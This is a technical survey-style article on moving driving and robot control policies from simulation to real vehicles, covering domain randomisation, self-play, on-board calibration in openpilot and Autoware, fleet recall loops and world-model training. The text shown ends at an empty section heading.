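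OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced a way to widen the ranges automatically. Training began with no variation. From time to time the software set one parameter to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It moved that edge outwards by a small step if the policy did well, and back in if it did badly. For a car, the range for tyre grip might start at exactly 0.9, then grow to between 0.85 and 0.95. The task gets harder only as fast as the policy improves, and nobody has to guess the final range. The real hand solved the cube in about 60% of attempts from moderate scrambles and 20% from the hardest. However, the method keeps widening a range as long as the policy does well, whether or not any real machine has such properties.

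### Working out which vehicle it is driving

A policy that reacts only to the current observation has to use one compromise for all the vehicles it might be driving. A policy with memory can do better because the vehicle's responses to earlier commands carry information about its parameters.

The van turned a third less than the car for the same command, so a policy with a record of its past commands and the vehicle's responses can distinguish between the two. In the notation of the previous section, this record is the data in p(θ | data), and the best policy with memory acts as though it had calculated those probabilities. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming the calculation, because it favours networks whose memory retains information that improves the score, often including which vehicle is being driven.

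OpenAI found indirect evidence of this in the hand. When they erased the network's memory partway through a simulated run, the hand's movements slowed down and then sped up again, as if the policy were relearning how the hand behaved. The evidence from driving is weaker. Sisask and colleagues trained one network with memory and one that uses only the current input, and these scored 30 and 29 out of 100 respectively on CARLA's main test routes. The networks also differ in other ways, and nobody checked whether the one with memory had inferred its steering factor.

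Another option is to give the policy the vehicle's parameters directly. In Gigaflow, each simulated driver receives its vehicle's size and steering response as inputs. The policy then doesn't have to infer these values, but on a real vehicle someone has to measure them first.

Memory also matters when the simulator leaves something out. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, consider a simulator that models NAO, a small walking robot, as a point with a position and a velocity. A steady robot and one about to topple can have the same position and velocity but need different commands, and only what happened just before distinguishes them.

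Varying the parameters of the moving point does not help here, because no parameter value makes a point fall over. Domain randomisation can compensate for inaccurate parameter values much better than for missing physics. Deng and colleagues therefore use a small amount of data from the target robot to learn history-dependent corrections to the simulator. In one test, policies learned to guide a point through a maze and then had to guide a simulated four-legged robot. The plain policy hit the wall at the first corners. The policy trained with domain randomisation reached the goal but strayed from its intended path, and training in the corrected simulator gave a higher success rate.

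### DARPA's TIAMAT programme

DARPA is testing a more ambitious version of the idea in a programme called TIAMAT (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies). It would train models on several different simulators, not just different settings of one. In DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), programme manager Alvaro Velasquez argues that modelling everything in high fidelity makes a learned model overfit to the simulation's dynamics, meaning that it learns details that are true only of that simulator. He expects rough simulators to produce far more data and so to help models generalise instead of memorise. Noorani and colleagues support the overfitting claim by citing an experiment on indoor navigation, which a later section examines.

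The simulators must have something in common for the policy to learn. Noorani and colleagues call these common elements semantic anchors. Doors, for example, look very different, but all of them give access to something. Traffic laws could be semantic anchors for driving. One simulator might draw a roundabout as a ring of squares on a grid and another as a smooth curve, but drivers in both have to give way to vehicles already on it. A policy that has learned this rule, rather than the look of either simulator, could apply it on a real roundabout.

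The goal is to move a model to a new mission or vehicle on the same day, whereas DARPA says the usual approach takes weeks or months. Noorani and colleagues connect this goal to the Air Force's 24-hour planning cycle, which leaves no time to build a detailed simulator and train a model in it.

TIAMAT has two phases of 18 months. In the first, teams transfer models between simulators. They receive unfamiliar indoor and outdoor simulated environments, have an hour to explore and adjust, and then face a new task in each. The second phase uses hardware. Teams will have eight hours to practise with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on the terrain of the final test, and the organisers plan to measure the difference between performance in the simulators and on the robot. A separate challenge uses autonomous racing cars to test planning and control at high speed, where tyre grip may differ from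 what the policy was trained on. In its original announcement, DARPA planned for six teams, to be cut to three after the first phase. Noorani and colleagues later counted 14 teams.

No competition results appear to be public, and the programme's page, DARPA's *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, still describes both phases in the future tense. The case for TIAMAT therefore rests on argument for now, and that argument has a gap because many simulators can share the same mistake. If all of them leave out tyre slip, a policy trained to rely on what they have in common will learn that tyres never slip. Noorani and colleagues take encouragement from language models, which became flexible through broad training, but those models learned from text that people wrote, whereas a rough simulator's data comes from its designers' assumptions.

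The planned measurements would show whether the teams' methods transfer. To test the claim about overfitting, someone would also have to train a policy in a single high-fidelity simulator and run it on the same robot.

### Self-play in a world of boxes

Varying the vehicle does not make the surrounding traffic more realistic. Self-play deals with traffic by having the policy drive every car. As the policy improves, so do the other drivers, and the situations get harder without anybody designing them.

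If all the drivers behaved alike, the policy would learn to deal only with drivers like itself. Gigaflow therefore gives each driver different priorities by varying the rewards and penalties for events such as reaching the destination, colliding and leaving the lane. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy receives the priorities of the driver it controls as an input, but not those of other drivers. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

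This variety seems to matter more than the amount of practice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes policies trained by self-play for 100 billion steps without varied rewards. More training did not close the performance gap between driving among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a standard traffic model. According to the paper, Gigaflow's varied rewards solved this problem.

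Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one Gigaflow policy on three public benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best specialised system on each without training on any of them. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, nine of which the researchers attributed to sensor noise or impossible starting positions. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

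The policy also reportedly drove more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. This comparison is weak evidence of safety on the road, because every other driver in the test was a copy of the policy set to prioritize safety.

None of these tests involved a real vehicle. The maps, starting positions and perception errors in nuPlan and Waymax come from recorded driving, but the cars' motion is simulated. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait for work on transfer. Gigaflow's simplified physics also leaves a large gap between simulation and real driving. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a rival simulator, criticises Gigaflow for giving all road users homogeneous dynamics. They differ in size and responsiveness, but the same simple equations move a bicycle and a lorry, and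 neither can skid.

The attempt by Sisask and colleagues to reproduce the approach, as a step towards driving a real car in Tartu, Estonia, was much less successful. Their CARLA scores of about 30 compare with Gigaflow's 93. Their networks were a tenth of the size, and the two had 630 and 57 years of practice instead of 9,500, which may explain much of the difference. Some failures, though, came directly from simplifications in the simulator:

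- It represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane, with a penalty for crossing it. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to get round the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected.
- It has no penalty for ignoring a give-way line. In 63 staged encounters the cars never collided, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome only once.

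The second failure is more worrying for real roads. Copies of a policy can develop their own convention about who goes first, which works among the copies but fails when they meet a human driver who follows the actual rules.

Gigaflow's policy also needs the exact position of everything around it, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, add simple camera views in which vehicles are blocks and traffic lights are small spheres. They first train a policy that receives exact positions, then train a second network to copy its driving using the images. Finally, they retrain the perception part on matching pairs of real and simulated images, leaving the planning part unchanged.

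When tested in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from recorded drives, a network trained this way scored 33.2 on average, against 20.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. So a policy can learn useful driving in a world of blocks. But in a stronger version of the network the advantage shrank to 38.5 against 35.7, and on the most extreme scenarios the network trained on human driving did better, by 32.5 to 21.6.

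*DriveZero* (2026) describes a driving policy from Xiaomi, trained in simulated scenes that start from recorded traffic. The policy normally controls one car in each scene. For real-world deployment, Xiaomi uses a version trained with self-play, in which the policy also controls some of the other cars, because replayed and rule-based traffic does not react as real drivers do. Self-play brought only a small benefit on the nuPlan benchmark, which Xiaomi attributes to the simple rules that control the other cars there. If that is right, nuPlan cannot measure the benefit of self-play, and measuring it would require road tests with and without self-play.

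| Work | Training | Benchmark tests | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Self-play on synthetic maps | CARLA, nuPlan, Waymax | No |
| Sisask and colleagues | Self-play on a map of Tartu | CARLA, Waymax | Planned |
| Rowe and colleagues | Self-play with simple images, then real images for perception | HUGSIM, NAVSIM-v2 (recorded scenes) | No |
| *DriveZero* | Simulation from recorded scenes, with self-play for the road version | nuPlan, NAVSIM, HUGSIM | Yes |

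### The price of caution

The main objection to broad training is that a policy prepared for everything has to drive as if the worst might be true. Braking makes this easy to calculate. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s the car needs about 23 m when μ = 0.9, which is typical of dry asphalt, and 68 m when μ = 0.3, roughly packed snow. A policy that cannot tell which road it is on, and has to be safe on both, must leave 68 m to anything it might have to stop for. On a dry road 45 m of that is unnecessary. Alternatively it could keep the 23 m and slow down, but then it would have to drive at 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h instead of 72.

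Domain randomisation maximises average reward, so it does not guarantee a cautious policy. Suppose that a policy loses one point per run for the time spent leaving a long gap, and 50 points for a crash. If one run in a hundred is slippery and the short gap always leads to a crash there, the short gap loses an average of half a point per run. Training will then produce a policy that leaves the short gap and sometimes crashes. If one run in twenty is slippery, the short gap loses an average of 2.5 points, and the policy will leave the long gap on every run. How often the engineer includes slippery runs therefore matters as much as whether they are included at all.

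Memory is of limited help in estimating friction, because a car cruising in a straight line uses very little of its grip and moves almost the same way on asphalt and on snow. The difference would become clear only when the car braked hard, which is too late. The policy would need other evidence, such as the air temperature, the look of the road or a light test of the brakes.

Gigaflow avoids the problem by leaving out slippery roads. All its vehicles can brake at up to 5 m/s², so they can stop from 20 m/s in about 40 m. A policy that relied on this braking would overshoot by 28 m on packed snow. Sisask and colleagues vary friction, but only between 0.7 and 1.3.

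Supporters of domain randomisation reply that asphalt and snow don't have to be in the same training range. If μ varies only between 0.8 and 0.9, the longest stop from 20 m/s is 25.5 m, and a policy that allows for it brakes less than 3 m earlier than necessary. Engineers could train one policy for dry roads and another for winter, or supply an estimate of friction as an input, as Gigaflow does with steering response. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) likewise recommends that developers of walking robots calibrate the simulator first, then vary its parameters by amounts based on measurements. Narrow ranges make the policy less cautious, but they require the measurements that broad training was supposed to avoid, and a car using the dry-road policy still has to detect snow when it first appears.

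## The case for a general model calibrated on board

Supporters of the third view would measure only a few values and leave much of that work to the vehicle's own software. Much of what a policy learns about driving, such as where the lane goes, who gives way and how much room a cyclist needs, applies to every vehicle. A car and a van differ mainly in a few physical quantities, such as wheelbase, tyre stiffness, steering delay and camera angle. Engineers can therefore train one policy for all vehicles and confine the differences to a small separate part, whose values they measure at installation or the software estimates while driving.

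The main advantage of a general model is that adapting it to another vehicle takes little work. The policy stays the same, and a technician determines a few numbers instead of fitting a simulator and retraining the policy in it. The numbers are also easy to check for errors such as a wheelbase of 36 m, whereas nobody can spot one bad weight among the millions in a network.

### Commanding a path instead of a steering angle

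For this to work, the policy's output has to mean the same thing on every vehicle. In *Sim2Real-AD*, the policy outputs an intended motion, which consists of a speed and a path curvature κ (one divided by the radius of the turn). A vehicle-specific layer then computes the commands:

δ = arctan(L κ)

u = K_p e + K_i Σ e Δt + K_d Δe/Δt

- δ is the angle of the front wheels and L the wheelbase. The layer divides δ by the largest angle the wheels can reach, δ_max, to get a steering command as a fraction of full steering.
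- u is the throttle or brake command, e is the intended speed minus the actual speed, Δt is the time between control steps, and Δe is the change in e since the last step.
- K_p, K_i and K_d are gains. They set how strongly the layer reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

In the simulator, the car has a wheelbase of 2.875 m and its wheels turn up to 70 degrees, so a turn of 20 m radius takes 11.7% of full steering. The real vehicle was an electric Ford van with a wheelbase of 3.67 m and a limit of 38.5 degrees. On the van, 11.7% would produce a turn of about 47 m radius, so the layer commands 27% to keep the radius at 20 m.

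The layer has only five parameters. The developers took the wheelbase and steering limit from the van's manual, and found the three gains in about ten minutes by commanding sudden changes of speed on a straight road. Calibrating the camera took longer. A standard network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and a formula projects the labels onto an overhead map of the surroundings, which the policy takes as input. The developers had to measure the camera's height, angle and lens properties for this formula, which brought the total calibration time to about 30 minutes.

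The layer leaves out the understeer coefficient K. This hardly matters at 15 km/h, where understeer would make the van from the car-and-van example turn about 2% less than commanded. At 72 km/h the shortfall would be 31%, so a layer for faster driving has to include K.

The layer also cannot make a vehicle carry out a command that exceeds its physical limits. By the same formula, the simulated car can turn with a radius of about 1 m, but the Ford needs 4.6 m. A policy that plans a tight turn because its simulated car could make it will run wide in the van. A policy also has to know a loaded van's stopping distance before it decides how closely to follow. The policy itself therefore has to be given some vehicle properties, as it is given size and steering response in Gigaflow.

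### Sixty runs in a van

Sim2Real-AD reports tests of the van in three situations, with 20 runs in each and no further training. The van succeeded in 18 runs when following another vehicle, 16 when passing a stationary obstacle and 15 at a stop sign. A safety driver sat in the van, a fixed safety layer capped its speed at 15 km/h, and all the runs took place on one day in Madison, Wisconsin.

They also ran a second policy, which differed only in the reward used in training, through the same layer. It succeeded in just 14, 5 and 2 runs. So calibration can transfer a policy to a new vehicle only if the policy is already good.

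The van never drove without the layer, so these runs do not show how much it contributed. The simulator results are more informative and show that a general interface has a drawback. The table gives success rates for three policies on ten routes in CARLA.

| Policy | Direct commands, perfect overhead map | Action layer, perfect map | Action layer, map from camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 63% | 20% | 20% |
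| VLM-RL | 40% | 37% | 20% |
| DriveVLM-RL (best on the van) | 57% | 37% | 27% |

For each policy, the two columns with the action layer come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But ChatScene-SAC's drop from 63% to 20% is large. It had learned abrupt manoeuvres that the speed controller could not reproduce, and the developers think tighter tuning would recover some of the loss. When they gave the best policy the camera-based map without retraining it or adding the action layer, it succeeded on 20% of routes, compared with 27% for the full method.

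*Sim2Real-AD* also offers a mathematical guarantee that the loss of reward on the real vehicle is no more than the sum of three terms, for perception error, control error and the remaining difference between simulated and real observations. The third term is at most

2 R_max d / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest reward per step, d measures how much the two distributions of observations differ (from 0 to 1), and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With the developers' value of γ = 0.98, a d of only 0.01 makes the term equal to 50 R_max, the most reward that any policy could collect. The guarantee is therefore useful only if simulated and real observations are almost identical.

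### Estimating the steering gain while driving

A wheelbase needs measuring only once, but load and tyre stiffness change, so the software has to keep estimating their effect. Suppose the van from the earlier example starts out with the car's values. For small angles, the layer assumes that

r = g δ, with g = v / (L + K v²)

where r is the yaw rate and g is the steering gain. At 20 m/s the car's gain is 20/3.5 = 5.71 per second, but the van's true gain is 20/5.2 = 3.85. Recursive least squares corrects g after every measurement, without storing the old ones:

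g_new = g + [P δ / (λ + P δ²)] × (r − g δ)

P_new = P / (λ + P δ²)

- r − g δ is the difference between the measured and predicted yaw rates.
- P is the uncertainty about g, relative to the noise in the yaw-rate sensor (the variance of one divided by the variance of the other).
- λ is the forgetting factor. At 1, all measurements count equally. Slightly below 1, old measurements gradually lose their weight, which lets g follow a changing vehicle.

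If the engineer expects g to be wrong by about 1 per second and the sensor by about 0.02 rad/s, P starts at 1²/0.02² = 2,500. At a steering angle of 0.02 rad, P δ² is 1. With λ = 1 and no noise in the readings, the first measurement moves g halfway to the true value, to 4.78. The second brings g to 4.47, and by the ninth it is 4.03. With that estimate, the layer commands 0.028 rad to turn at 0.114 rad/s, close to the 0.030 rad that the van needs. The engineer can also calculate K from g and the known wheelbase, and use it to correct the steering at other speeds.

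The open-source driving software Autoware uses the same recursion for its pedals. A table lists the acceleration that each pedal position produces at each speed, with default values for a Lexus. The Autoware Foundation's *accel_brake_map_calibrator* corrects each cell of the table from driving data. It discards measurements taken on slopes, in sharp turns or while the pedal is moving fast, because these would spoil the estimate.

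### Legged robots and drones

Engineers can easily estimate a steering gain because they know the equation it belongs to. They have no equation that simple for a walking robot on mud or a drone in a gust, but two systems from the early 2020s showed how learning could make up for the lack of one.

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in two stages. First, a base policy learned to walk in simulation while receiving a short list of numbers that summarised hidden properties such as friction and load. The simulator has exact values for these properties but a real robot does not, so a second network, the adaptation module, learned to reproduce the list from the robot's recent commands and movements. On the real robot, the module supplies the list and updates it as the robot moves, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

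The robot had no failures on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass or a dirt pile. It succeeded in 70% of trials walking down steps on a trail and 80% of trials crossing piles of cement and pebbles. Its training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground, and its developers had not calibrated the simulator or trained the robot further in the real world.

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) describes a drone controller that divides the work differently. It represents the aerodynamic force that the basic physics model misses as a sum:

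force ≈ a₁ φ₁(x) + a₂ φ₂(x) + … + a_n φ_n(x)

Here x is the drone's state. The functions φ come from a neural network that the developers trained on 12 minutes of flight data and then froze, so only the coefficients a change in flight. Estimating them is the steering-gain problem with several gains and with the network's outputs in place of the steering angle. During training, the developers used a second network to identify the wind condition from φ, and trained the first to make that identification fail. This kept wind-specific information out of φ, so the coefficients had to represent it.

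In wind tunnel tests with winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than it did under leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers. Because the method updates only a few linear coefficients, its developers could also prove that the controller is stable, which is much harder when the whole network is updated continually. But the method works only if the same functions φ can describe every wind the drone meets.

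### Cameras that calibrate themselves

Production cars already do some calibration on board, most visibly with cameras. If a camera points one degree to the side of where the software assumes, an object 50 m ahead appears almost 0.9 m out of place. NVIDIA's *Feature-based Camera Self-Calibration* states that lane keeping needs such accurate camera angles that relying on factory calibration alone is unrealistic.

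Software can find the camera's angles from the vanishing point, where parallel lane lines appear to meet in the image. The further this point lies from where a perfectly aligned camera would show it, the more the camera is tilted up or down (pitch) or turned sideways (yaw). The textbook chapter *Extrinsic Camera Calibration* simulates a car with a misaligned camera. The car drifts away from the middle of its lane, then returns once the software has processed enough images of the road to correct the angles.

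NVIDIA's method needs no lane lines, because it tracks points in the image to find which way the camera is moving and compares this with the car's own motion. The specification requires pitch and yaw errors to fall below 0.2 degrees in under 3.5 minutes. An error of 0.2 degrees shifts a point 50 m away by about 17 cm. Roll, the camera's rotation about its viewing direction, can be measured only when the car turns, so NVIDIA allows up to six strong turns to measure it.

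Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras* states that a new Model X typically needs 20 to 25 miles of driving to calibrate. Until then, some functions are unavailable, including automatic emergency braking.

### What openpilot learns about each car

The best-documented example of on-board calibration in everyday use is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai. It runs in hundreds of car models, on a device that owners attach to the windscreen. The same driving network has to work in all of them, so the software straightens the camera image before the network receives it and converts the path the network outputs into commands for the particular car.

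Because every owner mounts the device slightly differently, the software estimates the device's pitch and yaw. It assumes that roll is zero, according to the documentation of its *selfdrive.locationd* package. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) call this assumption impractical because installation errors are inevitable. comma.ai accepts a small error so that the software can calibrate on straight roads.

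Another program estimates three steering values: the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels), a tyre-stiffness factor, and the steering wheel's offset from centre. The *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, as it stood in 2024, uses a Kalman filter, which extends recursive least squares with a model of how each value can change over time. The filter compares the measured yaw rate with the rate a bicycle model predicts. At a single speed, a higher steering ratio and softer tyres can have the same effect, so the car must turn at different speeds before the filter can separate them.

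Many cars accept steering commands as a torque instead of an angle. For these, openpilot needs estimates of how much sideways acceleration a given torque produces and how much torque goes into overcoming friction. comma.ai first used averages for each car model. In *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022), it reported that the values also depend on tyre wear, tyre pressure, the road and the steering column, so averages did not suit every car of a model. Since then, the software has fitted the values to each individual car and saved them for the next drive.

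Steering delay also differs between cars of the same model. comma.ai added an estimator for it in *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025), but at first ran it in shadow mode, recording its estimates without using them. After checking data from customers' cars, the company switched the estimator on in *openpilot 0.10* (2025). It reported that the estimates converged reliably and that it expected more accurate steering on some cars. This is good evidence that cars can learn such values in ordinary use, but the size of the benefit is unclear because the company gave no figures comparing steering with and without the learned delay.

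### Too little information on a straight road

Calibrating on board, like fitting a simulator, requires driving that contains the right information, but engineers cannot choose the manoeuvres. In recursive least squares, the information in a measurement grows with the square of the steering angle. A reading at 0.001 rad, typical of a nearly straight motorway, therefore provides 1/400 as much information as one at 0.02 rad. For this reason, NVIDIA requires more than 10 m/s and gradual lane changes before its software calibrates the steering offset.

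Forgetting makes this worse. Suppose the van has made its nine measurements, so that P has fallen to 250, and then drives straight for 50 seconds with λ = 0.99 and ten updates a second. Each update divides P by 0.99, so P grows about 150-fold. When the van next turns, one reading moves g 94% of the way to the value it implies, even though ordinary sensor noise could put that value off by 1 per second.

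openpilot's programmers describe the same problem in a comment in their code: on long straight stretches the uncertainty kept growing and the values then changed abruptly. Their remedy is to feed the filter its own current estimate as a weak extra measurement, which stops the uncertainty from growing without limit. For steering torque, the software also waits until it has thousands of data points spread over gentle and firm steering to both sides. Until then it keeps the default values or those saved from earlier drives.

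These precautions stop the software from learning nonsense, but they can't supply missing information. The torque estimator discards any turn with more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so it would discard the steady turn in the car-and-van example, where the car reaches 2.3 m/s². The learned values therefore describe gentle driving and may be wrong in an emergency swerve.

### Wet roads and worn tyres

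The software may also treat a temporary condition as a property of the vehicle. Suppose a slippery road halves the stiffness of the van's tyres. This doubles K to 0.008, and the steering gain at 20 m/s drops from 3.85 to 2.94. Once the software has learned the lower gain, it steers more to compensate. If the van then reaches a dry road, it will turn 31% more sharply than intended until the software corrects its estimate.

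openpilot resets the stiffness factor at the start of every drive for this reason. A comment in the code explains that wet conditions can lower the estimate, that it would then be too low on the next drive, and that the software has no way to detect this. The reset doesn't help when the road dries halfway through a drive.

A fault can be harder to notice because the software compensates for it. In the earlier example, a 10% loss of stiffness in the car's rear tyres reduced K from 0.002 to about 0.0013. openpilot multiplies front and rear stiffness by the same factor, which divides K by that factor, so a factor of about 1.5 would best match the car's behaviour in steady turns. The car would steer accurately, but the software would have recorded all four tyres as about 50% stiffer, when the rear two were softer and the car was closer to oversteering in a swerve.

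Systems usually deal with this by setting limits on the estimates. openpilot treats its estimates as invalid if the stiffness factor leaves the range 0.2 to 5, or if the steering ratio is less than half or more than twice the standard value for that car model. Limits this wide catch a broken sensor but not the worn tyres, whose factor of 1.5 lies well inside them. Narrower limits would catch more faults but would also reject some healthy cars with heavy loads or unusual tyres. A sudden change is probably a better warning than an extreme value. openpilot does something similar with its camera calibration. The tests reproduced in Qodo's *Testing Camera-Odometry Calibration Implementation in OpenPilot* check that calibration restarts if pitch or yaw shifts too far.

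### Changes after approval

An inspector approves a car with particular parameter values, but a car that calibrates itself will later drive with different values. No two cars in the fleet will then behave exactly alike, and a fault may appear in only one of them.

Supporters can answer that very little changes on board. In openpilot and in Kumar and colleagues' robot, the networks' weights stay fixed and only a few estimates vary. If those estimates have limits, engineers can test the vehicle across the permitted range before approval, which is feasible for three or four values but not for the millions of weights in a network that keeps training. The changes can also be slow. openpilot adjusts its torque values gradually over minutes and keeps the main one within 30% of the standard value for that car model, so one bad reading has little effect.

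Another option is to let a person make the final decision. Autoware's program recommends an update when the corrected pedal table has less than 70% of the old table's error, but an operator has to save the new table. *Sim2Real-AD* avoids the issue by calibrating once, before driving. Its safety layer also applies fixed limits that the policy cannot override, including an emergency stop if the van is more than 0.8 m from the lane centre.

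The policy can also learn to tolerate imperfect calibration. For *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai trained its policy with random errors in the steering, the steering delay and the correction for that delay. The company calls such noise essential for robust driving in the real world. This is domain randomisation again, but only over the small errors that remain after calibration.

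## The case for learning from vehicles in service

Fitting, randomising and calibrating all require engineers to decide in advance what might differ between the test-bed and the road. Supporters of the fourth view doubt that anyone can draw up a complete list. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, announced a recall over a collision at an intersection. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. A simulator's designers could have included that scene only if they had thought of it.

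Vehicles in service can also measure how often conditions such as slippery surfaces occur on the roads they use. With domain randomisation, an engineer has to guess what share of simulated runs should have slippery roads.

Supporters conclude that engineers should train models mainly on real driving, and should build their simulators from recordings of it rather than by hand. Such simulators start from the vehicle's own camera images and from real traffic, both of which hand-built simulators get wrong.

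### One turn of the loop

Vehicles in service record their sensor data and the software's decisions. Engineers search the recordings for failures, add those cases to the training data and retrain the model. They then replay the failures in simulation with the new version, along with many ordinary drives in case the fix has made something else worse. If the new version passes, they install it on the fleet, watch for new failures and start again.

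*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, for its first freeway recall, states that six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

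Waymo updated the first cars 29 days after the second set of failures and had the new software on every driverless car within another two weeks. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Being able to update every car after some of them fail is a real advantage over human drivers, who mostly have to learn from their own mistakes. But the recall filing describes only what the new software does, so outsiders cannot judge how Waymo retrained it or how well the simulated tests predicted its behaviour.

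Replaying a recording works only while the new software drives much like the old. If the new software brakes earlier, the camera view should change and the driver behind should react, but the recording contains neither change. Engineers therefore need a simulator that can continue a recorded scene in a new direction.

### Why a policy cannot simply copy people

The simplest way to use recordings is to train a policy to do what the human driver did. Engineers call this imitation learning. They also call it off-policy learning, because the training data doesn't include the results of the policy's own actions. Its weakness is that the recordings rarely show how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because competent drivers rarely drift there.

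Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the car into a situation missing from the recordings. A policy that cannot recover will be off course for an average of about 149 of the 600 steps in a one-minute drive, compared with about 6 for one that has learned to recover within a second.

comma.ai, the maker of openpilot, tested the effect directly. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained one policy by imitation and two others in simulators built from recordings. They then placed all three slightly off-centre in a lane in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator that none of them had trained in.

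| Test | Imitation only | Simulator from shifted images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error in predicting recorded drivers' paths | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The imitation policy predicted the recorded drivers' behavior most accurately but drove worst, so a company that judged its policies only against recordings would have released the wrong policy.

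### How a world model learns from recordings

comma.ai's simpler simulator shifts recorded images. It estimates the distance to every point in an image and redraws the scene as it would look from a slightly different position. This works for shifts of up to about four metres. The rest of the scene stays frozen, so a neighbouring driver will not react if the policy swerves towards them, and lamps and reflections look wrong at night.

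A world model generates the images instead. The idea goes back about ten years at comma.ai, to *Learning a Driving Simulator*, in which Santana and Hotz (2016) described a choice between coding a simulator by hand and learning one from examples. The version that Goff and colleagues describe predicts the next camera image from the preceding images, the positions from which the car took them and the car's next position. Its training data came from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving.

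The training uses a technique called diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture. For each training example, the computer blends a recorded image with noise:

x = τ ε + (1 − τ) o

- o is the recorded image, in compressed form.
- ε is random noise of the same size.
- τ is the share of noise, between 0 and 1.

The network receives x along with the earlier images and the car's positions, and learns to output o − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. To create a new image, the computer starts with pure noise and takes 15 steps. At each step, it predicts the direction again and moves one fifteenth of the way along it. If every prediction were perfect, it would end at ε + (o − ε), which is o.

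Each generated image becomes part of the input for the next, so small flaws build up. To counter this, comma.ai added noise to the earlier images in about 30% of training examples, which taught the network to produce a good next image from flawed ones.

A simulator also needs some way to tell the policy what it should have done. comma.ai gets this from the end of the recording. A second output of the world model, the "plan", receives images of where the human driver was a few seconds later and predicts a human-like path from the car's current position to that point. If the policy has drifted half a metre to the left, the plan leads back into the lane. One step of training then goes as follows:

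1. The policy takes in the last two seconds of images and outputs a path curvature and an acceleration.
2. A separate vehicle model converts these into the car's next position, with variations for effects such as wind and slow steering.
3. The world model generates the camera image from that position.
4. The plan supplies the action that would bring the car back towards the human driver's path, and training adjusts the policy to match it.

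Keeping the vehicle model separate from the world model helps with transfer. The world model uses positions rather than steering commands, so engineers can change the simulated vehicle without retraining the world model. The fleet's recordings show how the road looks and how traffic behaves, but engineers still have to model the tyres and steering through fitting or randomisation.

Other developers use rewards instead of a human path. The policy then learns to maximise

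E[ r(z₁, a₁) + r(z₂, a₂) + … + r(z_H, a_H) ]

where z is the world model's compressed description of the scene, a the policy's action, r the reward and H the number of imagined steps. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that this needs far less real interaction but makes the policy sensitive to the world model's errors. Recordings can mislead a world model about cause and effect. People usually merge after another driver has left room, so a model trained on their driving may predict that starting to merge makes room appear, and a policy could learn to exploit that.

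comma.ai's model had measurable errors of its own. When the experimenters moved the simulated car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a smaller shift than they had commanded.

### Five hundred drivers

comma.ai then gave both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. The policies controlled only the steering, and conventional software controlled the speed. Drivers kept the system switched on for 48.1% of the distance with the policy trained on shifted images, over 47,047 trips, and for 52.5% with the one from the world model, over 40,026 trips.

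Goff and colleagues believe they were the first to train a policy inside a world model and put it on the road, and that is the main value of the result. The engagement figures measure whether drivers found the system useful, but not how often they had to correct it. The four-point difference could also come from the roads people drove. The older simulator did as well in the lane tests, so the evidence for practising in recorded scenes is much stronger than the evidence that a world model is the best way to create them.

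### Snow, tornadoes and elephants

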